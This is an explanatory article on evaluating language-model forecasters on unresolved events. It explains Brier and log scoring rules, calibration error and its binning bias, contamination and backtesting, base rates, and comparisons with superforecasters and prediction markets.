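# Testing the calibration of AI models on real-world events that have not yet resolved

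## What it means to test a model on events that have not happened yet

A forecasting test compares a forecaster's stated probabilities with what later happens. The forecaster gives a number, say a 20% chance that a government will fall before March. The tester records the number and the date, then waits for the outcome. Weather forecasters have taken such tests since at least 1950, and political forecasters since the 1980s. More recently, researchers have asked the same sort of question of large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT.

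A model may have seen the answer to an ordinary exam question in its training text. Nobody has yet written down the outcome of a future event, so the model can only estimate it. Testers mostly want to know whether events to which a model gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) sees a further use for such tests. He writes that experts and language models share a talent for plausible self-justification, and that seeing how a forecast turns out helps people judge the explanation that came with it.

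### One question from opening to score

A forecasting question needs wording precise enough that people who made different forecasts will agree on whether the event happened. On September 1, 2011, a US government forecasting tournament asked whether government forces would have a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by December 31. It defined "lethal" as causing at least one civilian death. That definition, the region and the deadline made up the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no.

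Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that their best human forecasters began at roughly 20%. This was the base rate, the share of such questions that would have resolved yes in earlier four-month periods. As quiet weeks passed, they sensibly lowered the figure because less time remained for anything to happen. Then on December 11 a Chinese fisherman, caught working illegally in South Korean waters, stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass, and the question resolved yes.

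Once a question resolves, forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecast of 20% for the China Sea question, which resolved yes, would score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Teams with training in probability averaged 0.72, the same as a steady forecast of about 15%, and untrained people working alone did slightly better at 0.66. (Mellers and colleagues use an older version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so their printed figures are twice as large.)

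Over the whole tournament, the trained teams comfortably beat the untrained individuals. Events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, so a single outcome cannot show whether 15% was a poor estimate or a good one followed by an unlikely result. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for needing questions in bulk. Suppose 20 unrelated events each have a true chance of 70%. The share that happens will typically miss 70% by about ten percentage points in either direction, so a forecaster who said 60% throughout could easily look right. It takes more than 80 events before a ten-point gap amounts to two standard errors, the customary threshold for taking a difference seriously.

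Models go through the same steps. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for automated forecasters. One question for early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file the first registration papers for a stock market listing before March 15. Metaculus's standard prompt contains the question, some background, the resolution criteria, a summary of recent news and today's date. The model first writes how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to no, and one that leads to yes. Its last line contains only its forecast, given as a probability.

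Bosse and colleagues used software to draft 14,073 questions from 2,500 pieces of text, most of them news articles, between September 27 and October 2, 2025. Automatic checkers removed drafts that were ambiguous, trivial or hard to settle from public sources, and a last pass removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions. Other programs searched the web for evidence in late October. The questions were due to resolve by December 31, and in January 2026 another set of programs looked up the outcomes: 436 yes, 1,058 no, and 5 annulled, meaning dropped without a score.

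An expert then settled 100 of the questions by hand, at about 13 minutes each, and disagreed with the software on four. The software had recorded two outcomes the wrong way round and had answered two questions that should have been annulled. The expert would have annulled three questions in total, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of data it depended on. The recorded outcomes in these tests therefore contain errors too, here at a rate of around 5%.

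The wait can also be much longer than three months. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reprints a 2018 question on whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. The question may stay open until the end of 2034.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be good in two different ways. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events given 70%, about 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. (Statisticians often call the second property "resolution", an unlucky name in a field where questions also resolve.)

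Suppose that it rains on three days out of ten, and that three people had forecast the rain.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Outcomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% on all ten days | Rain on 3 of the 10 | 0.21 |
| B | 60% on three days, 40% on seven | Rain on all 3, and on none of the 7 | 0.16 |
| C | 60% on five days, 0% on five | Rain on 3 of the first 5, and on none of the others | 0.12 |

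Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so A's forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. B separates wet days from dry ones without a mistake but is poorly calibrated, since it rained every time B said 60% and never when B said 40%. C is calibrated and discriminates fairly well. B's fault is easier to fix than A's. A listener who notices the pattern can read B's 60% as "certain" and B's 40% as "no chance", and from then on has perfect forecasts. Relabelling can't improve A's forecasts, because they don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

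A good calibration figure on its own may only mean that a model has learned how often things happen in general. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hundred cardinals electing one of themselves pope, with one forecasting question per cardinal. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster's calibration looks worse, because one of the five front-runners (20%) won when the forecast for each was 10%. But the second forecast is more useful, and it also has a better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

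Testers measure calibration by sorting forecasts into bins, such as 58% to 62%, and comparing the forecasts in each bin with the share of those events that happened. Miscalibration tends to show at the extremes. In the 2011 tournament, Mellers and colleagues found their forecasters well calibrated overall, but forecasts of 100% were correct only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the time a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth.

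### Why a fixed set of questions goes stale

Every language model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data is said to contain nothing. "Will a nuclear weapon be detonated in 2023?" is a fair question for a model whose cutoff falls before the end of 2023, even if it is asked in 2024. For next year's model, trained on newer text, the same question is about the past. The test is then contaminated, which means that the answers, or strong hints of them, are in the model's training data or in what it sees during the test. This can happen without anyone cheating, because cutoffs advance while a fixed question set stays the same. Karger and colleagues give the example of a set of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. By the time they wrote, the newest models already had cutoffs later than those dates.

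A model's stated training cutoff may not be exact, because developers keep adjusting the model after its main training, and this later work can bring in newer facts. Developers also have a financial interest in good benchmark scores. Questions about the future avoid this problem because an outcome that does not exist on the day of the forecast cannot be in any training data, whatever cutoff the developer states.

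A live test records forecasts before the outcomes exist. Paleka and colleagues call it the gold standard, but the results take months or years to arrive. A developer who wants to compare two versions of a model this week will use a backtest, in which the model forecasts questions that have already resolved, normally after its training cutoff, as if the date were earlier. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a collection of such questions, gives the forecast date with the words "treat this as today" and instructs the model not to forecast from memory of how the event turned out. A backtest gives scores at once, but the tester has to keep the known outcomes from the model. Some tests fall in between. Bosse and colleagues stored web research from October 2025 and later gave it to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released near the end of that year, with the October date in the model's instructions.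 This kept later news out of the evidence, although some of the events could already have resolved by the time the model made its forecasts.

### Markets and superforecasters

A Brier score of 0.15 is hard to interpret by itself, because anyone can score well on easy questions. Testers therefore compare a model's score with others' scores on the same questions, usually those of prediction markets and superforecasters.

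Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that a price of $0.60 implies a 60% chance. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to get back 70 cents on average for every 60 spent, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who believes it is 50% bets against the event, which pushes the price down. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trusts these prices enough to train models on them instead of the outcomes when contracts are heavily traded. Prices are less trustworthy when there are few traders, and Karger and colleagues use only market questions with a lot of active trading, which also tend to be better questions.

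Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly ranked at the top of forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Between 2011 and 2015, the group competed in tournaments funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Each year it placed the most accurate 2% of its volunteers together in elite teams.

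Mellers and colleagues report that the first 60 superforecasters, who were picked for their past results, beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year. If those past results had been mostly luck, the group should have drifted back towards the average. Skill is the natural explanation, but the superforecasters also now had each other to work with, and they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

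Comparisons with models usually combine the superforecasters' forecasts by taking the median, the middle value when they are sorted. Each person's forecast contains some error, from misreading an article or favoring round numbers, for example. If people work separately, some of these errors make forecasts too high and others make them too low, so they largely cancel in the combined forecast. The mean also cancels errors, but a single extreme forecast can change it a lot. If five people say 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 90%, the mean is 29% and the median is 15%.

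Pooling can also leave a forecast too close to 50%. When each person has different good evidence that an event will happen, the group knows more than any member, so the pooled forecast should be further from 50% than the typical individual one. The Good Judgment Project corrected for this by moving pooled forecasts away from 50%, so that 70% might become 90%. Mellers and colleagues found this correction unnecessary for teams of superforecasters, because the members had already shared what they knew.

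### A short history

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was worried about forecasters who said whatever suited the scoring method instead of what they expected. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he proposed the Brier score as a remedy and tried it on ten real forecasts of rain. It rained three times. On today's scale the forecasts scored 0.095, better than the 0.21 that saying 30% every time would have scored. Brier also grouped a series of 85 forecasts by their stated probability. It rained half the time when the forecaster had said 80% or more.

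Tetlock applied the idea to politics. In 1988, he asked professionals to estimate the chances of events up to five years away, including a nonviolent end to apartheid and a coup against Gorbachev. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), they often struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance. They had no reward for accuracy and little timely feedback. The IARPA tournaments, which began in 2011 with five university groups, provided regular scores. After two years, the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 of the project's forecasts on 344 questions and found overconfidence of only about 3%.

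The early test sets for language models were backtests. Karger and colleagues list those of Andy Zou and colleagues from 2022 and Danny Halawi and colleagues from 2024. Both are fixed collections of resolved questions, and newer models quickly overtook the Halawi set. In 2024 the work moved to questions that were still open. Metaculus was running tournaments for automated forecasters by the third quarter of that year, and Karger and colleagues started ForecastBench, which issues a new set of questions every two weeks.

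## What different scoring rules reward

The scoring rule determines whether forecasters can gain by reporting something other than what they believe, as Brier feared. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q. A rule is strictly proper if the expected score is best only when q equals p. It is merely proper if reporting p ties with another report for the best expected score, and improper if another report does better.

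Whether a scoring rule is proper matters for language models too, even when a model has no information about how the tester will score it. A developer with ten versions of a model keeps the one with the best score, and some developers use the score as a training reward. Under an improper rule, they may keep the wrong version. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) argues that strictly proper rules are preferable for statistical models in general, even when no human forecaster is involved.

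### Why honesty is optimal under the Brier and log scores

Under the Brier score, the forecaster gets (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain q, so the forecaster cannot change it. The squared term is zero only when q = p. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.21. Saying 90% or 50% instead adds a penalty of 0.04, raising the expected score to 0.25. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* that the penalty for a given error does not depend on the true probability. Being ten points off adds 0.01 whether the true probability is 50% or 15%.

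The term p(1 − p) also means that even a perfect forecaster does not score zero. Hoessly simulated 300 events at a time, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who knew these probabilities typically scored 0.167, but the score varied through luck alone and fell between 0.144 and 0.190 in 95% of runs. Forecasts with random errors of up to 20 percentage points typically scored 0.179, well inside that range.

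A low Brier score doesn't show that forecasts are well calibrated. In a simulation with mostly predictable outcomes, forecasts that were all ten percentage points too high scored 0.064. Perfectly calibrated forecasts scored worse, at 0.168, in a simulation with less predictable outcomes.

The log score uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With a minus sign in front, so that lower is better, it is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. The expected score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). At the best report, the slope of this expression with respect to q is zero:

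−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 0, which gives q = p.

The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is the only minimum. Reporting q when you believe p adds p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) to the expected penalty, an amount called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For someone who believes 70%, saying 90% adds 0.154 and saying 50% adds 0.082. The log score therefore penalizes the overconfident error nearly twice as much, while the Brier score penalizes both errors equally.

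Log scores also have a direct meaning that Brier scores lack. If the questions are independent, the sum of a forecaster's log scores is the log of the probability it assigned to the whole set of outcomes. If one model's score, using natural logs, averages 0.1 higher than another's over 100 questions, it assigned the actual outcomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much probability. A Bayesian would use this ratio to decide which model to trust, and Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, counts it in favor of the log score.

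### Where the two rules disagree

The rules differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong.

| Probability given to an event that does not happen | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

A forecaster who believes 97% but says 99.9% incurs an expected Brier penalty of 0.029², or about 0.0008, roughly a fiftieth of the penalty for saying 90% when you believe 70%. The expected log penalty is about 0.07, around half the log penalty in the 70% case. Yet the forecaster has understated a 3% risk by a factor of thirty. If that is the risk of a dam failing, the error is serious, and a tester who looks only at Brier scores will hardly notice it. It would take around 550 independent questions of this kind for the Brier difference to reach two standard errors, and around 250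 for the log difference.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes a result by the statistician Mark Schervish that links proper scores for yes-or-no events to decisions. People act on forecasts at different thresholds. One person might cancel a picnic at a 30% chance of rain, while another evacuates a valley at a 1% chance of flooding. Each loses something by acting needlessly or by failing to act when the event happens. A proper score is a weighted sum of those losses across thresholds, and proper scores differ only in the weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%. The log score therefore suits people who act on small probabilities.

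The log score's weakness is that a single wrong forecast of 0% or 100% makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts are. Errors in the recorded outcomes make this worse. Suppose 2% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, as in the sample from Bosse and colleagues. An event with a true probability of 99.9% then has only a 97.9% chance of being recorded as a yes. An honest forecast of 99.9% therefore scores worse on average than a forecast of 97.9%, by 0.0004 under the Brier score but by 0.044 under the log score. Paleka and colleagues show that a model can improve its log score under such noise by "clamping", which means keeping every forecast within limits such as 2% and 98%.

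With more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score can favor a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a lower probability. Suppose Alice wins a four-way election. One forecaster gave her 45% and a single rival 55%. Another gave her 40% and each of the three rivals 20%. The Brier score adds up the squared errors on all four candidates, which comes to 0.605 for the first forecaster and 0.48 for the second, and lower is better. This can't happen under the log score, which depends only on the winner's probability. Du therefore wants the log score in every evaluation. But most tests of language models use yes-or-no questions, where the probability of "no" follows from that of "yes", so the argument doesn't apply. Bickel shows that with two outcomes the two rules always rank forecasters identically on a single question. The rankings can differ only when scores are averaged over several questions.

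### Accuracy and absolute error

Some papers report accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects the same accuracy from forecasting 51%, 70% or 100%. Accuracy is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and it can't distinguish a careful forecaster from a reckless one. High accuracy is also easy to achieve when most questions resolve the same way. A program that always answered "no" would have been 71% accurate on the questions from Bosse and colleagues. Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check but not as a primary measure.

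Absolute error is worse, although "the average distance from the truth" sounds like exactly what one would want to measure. Its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p).

Expected absolute error is a straight line in the reported probability q, so a forecaster minimizes it by reporting 0 or 1, unless their belief is exactly 50%. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70%, but only 0.30 from reporting 100%. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) reaches the same conclusion.

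### The Brier Index and its correction

Absolute error caught out even specialists in early 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, wanted a number that the public could read more easily than a Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

The index is 100% for perfect foresight and 50% for a constant forecast of 50%. The superforecasters' difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.086 became 70.6%, and the best models' 0.103 became 67.9%. An index of 70.6% does not mean that 70.6% of the forecasts were right. The original post said that the index was strictly proper because it always rises when the Brier score falls. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out that this doesn't follow, and the institute published a correction on March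 5.

With a single question, the square root cancels the square, so the index becomes 100% minus the absolute error, which is an improper score. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects an index of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58, while someone with the same belief who says 100% expects 70.

Taking the square root of the average Brier score gives forecasters less reason to exaggerate as questions are added. For independent questions that each have a 70% chance, the best report is still 100% with two questions, but about 87% with three. By ten questions, Kučinskas and colleagues find, it is very close to 70%. With more questions, the average Brier score varies less from its expected value, and taking the square root of a nearly fixed number creates almost no incentive to exaggerate. Skill scores, which compare a forecaster with a reference forecast, have a similar defect in small samples.

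The correction left the ForecastBench ranking unchanged. The institute averages the Brier scores over all questions before taking the square root, so a lower mean Brier score always gives a higher index. If it had computed an index for each question and then averaged those, it would have ranked models by absolute error. The institute also extends a straight line through past scores to estimate when models will match superforecasters. The change of scale moved that estimate from March to May 2027, although the forecasts had not changed.

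### Separating calibration from discrimination

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives an easy way to obtain them. Start with the forecasts as issued. Then make a recalibrated set, in which each forecast value is replaced by how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that value. Finally, make a set that states the overall base rate every time. The parts are differences between the Brier scores of these sets:

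- Miscalibration is the score of the issued forecasts minus the score of the recalibrated ones.
- Discrimination is the score of the base rate minus the score of the recalibrated forecasts.
- Uncertainty is the score of the base rate itself, which is b(1 − b) for a base rate b.

The Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency observed at that value. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", which is confusing because a larger value is worse. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the observed frequencies and the base rate.

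The table applies this to the three rain forecasters from the previous section, and to the two people who forecast the papal conclave.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B: 60% on wet days, 40% on dry | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| C: 60% on five days, 0% on five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
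| 1% for each of 100 cardinals | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10% for five front-runners, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

B discriminates perfectly but loses most of the benefit through bad calibration. The conclave forecaster who named front-runners lost 0.0005 in calibration and gained 0.0019 in discrimination. The Brier score is (0.99² + 99 × 0.01²)/100 = 0.0099 for the forecast that gave equal chances and (0.9² + 4 × 0.1² + 95 × 0.005²)/100 = 0.0085 for the forecast that named front-runners.

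The calibration penalty was unavoidable because only one cardinal can win. Among five forecasts of 10%, the observed frequency must be either 0% or 20%, even if 10% was exactly right for each. Naming favorites is risky. If an outsider had won, the second forecaster would have scored 0.0104, slightly worse than the forecaster who knew nothing. On these numbers, naming the five improves the expected score if their combined chance of winning is above about 28%.

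A language model may give each forecast value, such as 63% or 64.5%, only once. The "frequency observed at that value" is then just the outcome of one question. The recalibrated forecasts become perfect, so the whole Brier score counts as miscalibration and any forecaster gets the maximum discrimination. Testers avoid this by grouping similar forecasts into bins, but Siegert notes that if they use each bin's average forecast, the parts no longer add up exactly to the original score.

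### Calibration error depends on the bins

The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, for which the best possible score is zero. It is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency across the bins, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts.

Calibration error depends on how the forecasts are binned. Forecaster B has a gap of 40 points at both 40% and 60%, so with separate bins the error is 0.40. With both values in one bin, the average forecast is 46% and it rained on 30% of days, so the error is 0.16. The error is smaller because B's forecasts were too low on wet days and too high on dry ones, and these errors partly cancel when averaged.

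Narrow bins create the opposite problem, making a forecaster look less calibrated than it is. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 200 questions, with forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Chance alone produces a calibration error of about 0.07 with ten bins of 20 questions, and almost 0.10 with twenty bins of ten. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated this for image classifiers and found that the usual method, with 15 bins of equal width, gives large errors for a perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 cases. The bias is worst for the best-calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of cases did better than bins of equal width.

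Such errors can lead to choosing the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of ten image models. The method that did best on the usual measure was also best by their best estimate of the true calibration error for only three models. With their alternative measure, which adds bins as long as higher forecasts go with higher observed frequencies, the two agreed for seven.

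*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of forecasts. One proposal it cites is to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of forecasts, so that eight times as many forecasts means twice as many bins. *V-ECE* (2026) uses no bins and instead fits the relation between forecasts and outcomes with a classification algorithm.

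Even with better estimates, calibration error is not a proper score. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which every event has its own true probability between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who knows and reports these probabilities has a calibration error of at least one third if each distinct forecast gets its own bin, while one who always says 50% has an error close to zero. Wider bins shrink this gap but don't remove the incentive to give every event the same forecast. On every calibration measure known before that paper, replacing all forecasts with their average never makes a forecaster look worse, whatever the outcomes. The conclave problem is an instance of this.

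Hartline and colleagues also found a measure without this defect. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a random boundary. In each bin, it adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. It adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages over all possible boundaries. The usual formula divides by the size of each bin, so the contribution of chance depends on how the forecaster spreads out the forecasts. Their measure doesn't divide by bin size, so chance contributes the same expected amount wherever the forecasts fall, and only miscalibration adds to it.

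The result holds when all forecasts are submitted before any outcome is known. When outcomes arrive between forecasts, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure can be exactly truthful and still reliably distinguish calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. Suppose a forecaster has said 50% a hundred times and 53 of the events happened. If the forecaster then says 50% for six events that are certain not to happen, the record becomes 53 out of 106, and the calibration looks perfect even though the six new forecasts should have been 0%. The Brier score would give each of those six forecasts a penalty of 0.25.

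### How much the choice of rule changes the ranking

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, nobody can expect to beat a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. In every real test, though, neither of the two forecasters being compared does so, and strict propriety provides little basis for ranking them. Du notes that different strictly proper rules can rank two such forecasters in different orders.

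Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared the Brier score and the log score on real forecasts of world events. They used each score to rank ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One person, who made extreme forecasts that were sometimes wrong, came third on the Brier score and last on the log score. The best forecaster on the log score was fourth on the Brier score.

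On Brier scores, the crowd's average forecast beat 519 of 624 individuals, a standard "wisdom of crowds" result. Under a strictly proper rule that counts failing to foresee a change nearly nine times as much as a false alarm, it beat only 333, barely more than half. The average forecast did well when things stayed the same but badly when they changed.

The scoring rules agreed much more closely when Bickel compared them on the exam answers of 1,030 Stanford students, who gave probabilities for four options on each of 15 questions. Rankings by total score under the log score and a rule equivalent to the Brier score had a correlation of 0.991. The exam used the log score, so students had good reason to avoid probabilities at or near zero, which probably explains much of the agreement. The earlier sample of ten people and 21 questions is also small enough that a few bad misses can reorder the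 whole ranking.

Merkle and Steyvers found that the crowd's advantage hardly changed among rules that treat misses and false alarms alike, including the Brier and log scores. It disappeared when the rule weighted the two errors very differently. For most purposes, then, the relative weight of the two errors matters more than the exact formula. The choice between Brier and log matters mainly when some forecasters give probabilities near 0 or 1.

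### What a benchmark should report

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. Each compensates for a weakness in the others. If the tester limits extreme forecasts before computing the log score, they should publish the limit, because it sets the maximum penalty for a confident forecast that turns out wrong.

Readers need the number of forecasts and the choice of bins to interpret a calibration error. It also helps to report the error that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by chance. The tester can estimate this by simulating outcomes from the model's own probabilities many times and computing the calibration error each time. If the model's actual error is no larger than the simulated errors, the tester has found no miscalibration.

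The report should also include the score of a constant forecast at the base rate. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages over questions can give all uninformed constant forecasts the same score, so there is no common score to use as a universal zero. For example, if only one event in ten happens, saying 50% every time earns a Brier score of 0.25, while saying 10% every time earns 0.09 and takes no more insight into any particular event.

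A strictly proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe, but it doesn't stop a developer from computing five scores and advertising the most flattering one. Testers should name their main rule before the outcomes are known, and choose it based on which errors would hurt the people using the forecasts. They should also publish the individual forecasts so that anyone with different priorities can rescore them.

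## Base rates and comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. A score of 0.10 would be excellent on close elections but terrible on whether an earthquake above magnitude 9.3 will strike this year. Models released a year apart seldom answer the same questions, so anyone comparing them has to work out how much the questions affected each score.

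### What the base rate earns by itself

A forecaster who always states the base rate b earns the uncertainty term of the Murphy decomposition:

b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b).

Suppose a forecaster gives every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions that resolve yes. Its Brier score is 0.25 when half the questions resolve yes, about 0.21 for the questions from Bosse and colleagues (29% yes), and 0.0475 when one in twenty resolves yes.

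Paleka and colleagues show how this distorts an average. In their example, 50 questions are as uncertain as coin flips and 50 are about rare events with a 5% chance each. Someone who gives the right base rate on every question scores (0.25 + 0.0475)/2, or about 0.149. A specialist who predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% on every coin-flip question scores (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. A third forecaster gives the base rate on the rare events but improves the score on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of (0.15 + 0.0475)/2, or about 0.10. The third forecaster gets the best score, even though what the specialist did is nearly impossible.

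A calibrated forecaster can reach 0.15 by sorting the coin flips into events with an 82% chance and events with an 18% chance. Sorting them into 72% and 28% would tie with the specialist. The log score narrows the difference but doesn't reverse it. Perfect forecasts improve the score on the rare events by 0.20, and the 82/18 sorting improves the score on the coin flips by 0.22.

Paleka and colleagues write that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% events from 60% events. With equal numbers of questions, that holds only if the rare events have a chance of about 1% or less. Telling 40% events from 60% events improves the Brier score from 0.25, the result of always forecasting 50%, to only 0.24. Perfect forecasts of events with a 5% chance would improve the score by much more.

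The base rate also depends on how the questions are worded. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that a pooled base rate makes sense for rainy days but not for a mixture of elections, stock prices and disease counts, where the outcome labels are arbitrary. If 10 of 100 questions resolve yes and half of the 100 are reversed, so that "Will the minister resign?" becomes "Will the minister stay?", the base rate becomes about 50%, and the Brier score for always forecasting the base rate rises from 0.09 to 0.25. A forecaster who reverses the matching forecasts keeps the same Brier score but now appears to beat the base rate by 0.16 more. Merkle and Hartman propose repeating the calculation over many random relabelings and averaging the results.

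### The lean towards "no"

Forecasting questions tend to resolve no because their writers usually ask whether something will change by a deadline, and most things stay as they are over a few weeks. Questions that ask whether something will stay the same tend to resolve yes for the same reason. For example, ForecastBench includes a question on whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a world record in a month.

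Models have not always allowed for this. Metaculus's *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* reports that in the third quarter of 2024, events that a team of leading bots gave a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time. Lowering those forecasts to 12% would have improved the Brier score on those questions by 0.17², or about 0.03. Metaculus remarked that developers could make such a correction fairly easily. It requires no insight into any particular question, but it would worsen scores on a set of questions without the lean.

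Deadlines can also temporarily skew the resolved questions towards "yes". Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no until 2030. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions of this kind in January, each with a 20% chance of a yes by December. By the end of June about ten have resolved, all of them yes, and a forecaster who said 20% throughout has a Brier score of 0.64. By the end of the year the same forecasts should score about 0.16. The tester needs to wait for the deadline before scoring any of them.

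Many of the questions are also nearly settled when the forecasters see them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions, found that half of these questions had a market price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. If such a price is right, copying it has an expected Brier score of at most 0.0475, so even perfect foresight can improve on it by at most that much on average. Scores on these questions can reveal a bad forecaster but do little to distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

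Questions are also spread unevenly across topics. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulated, 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest, and used a handful of templates. Just over half of the questions from the betting site Polymarket were about sports. ForecastBench limits the effect by drawing 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions for each round and weighting the two groups equally. But a model that forecasts conflict statistics well may still forecast other topics poorly.

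### How far the questions move a score

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, tested seven models on 40 questions from the prediction market Manifold and measured how much of the variance in Brier score came from the question and how much from the model. The question accounted for 85.2% and the model for 0.5%. On 40 questions from ForecastBench, the shares were 77% and 3.2%. Seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely, as Jenkins and Cardei acknowledge. Which questions count as "hard" here also depends partly on luck. If every model gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, they all score badly. Still, it takes many questions to detect differences between models.

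By Dominus's figures, the market's own squared error across ForecastBench's market questions has a standard deviation of about 0.15. Two forecasters who each copied the market on a separate random set of 100 questions would therefore typically score about 0.02 apart. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, autumn 2025) reported a gap of the same size between superforecasters (0.081) and the best model (0.101).

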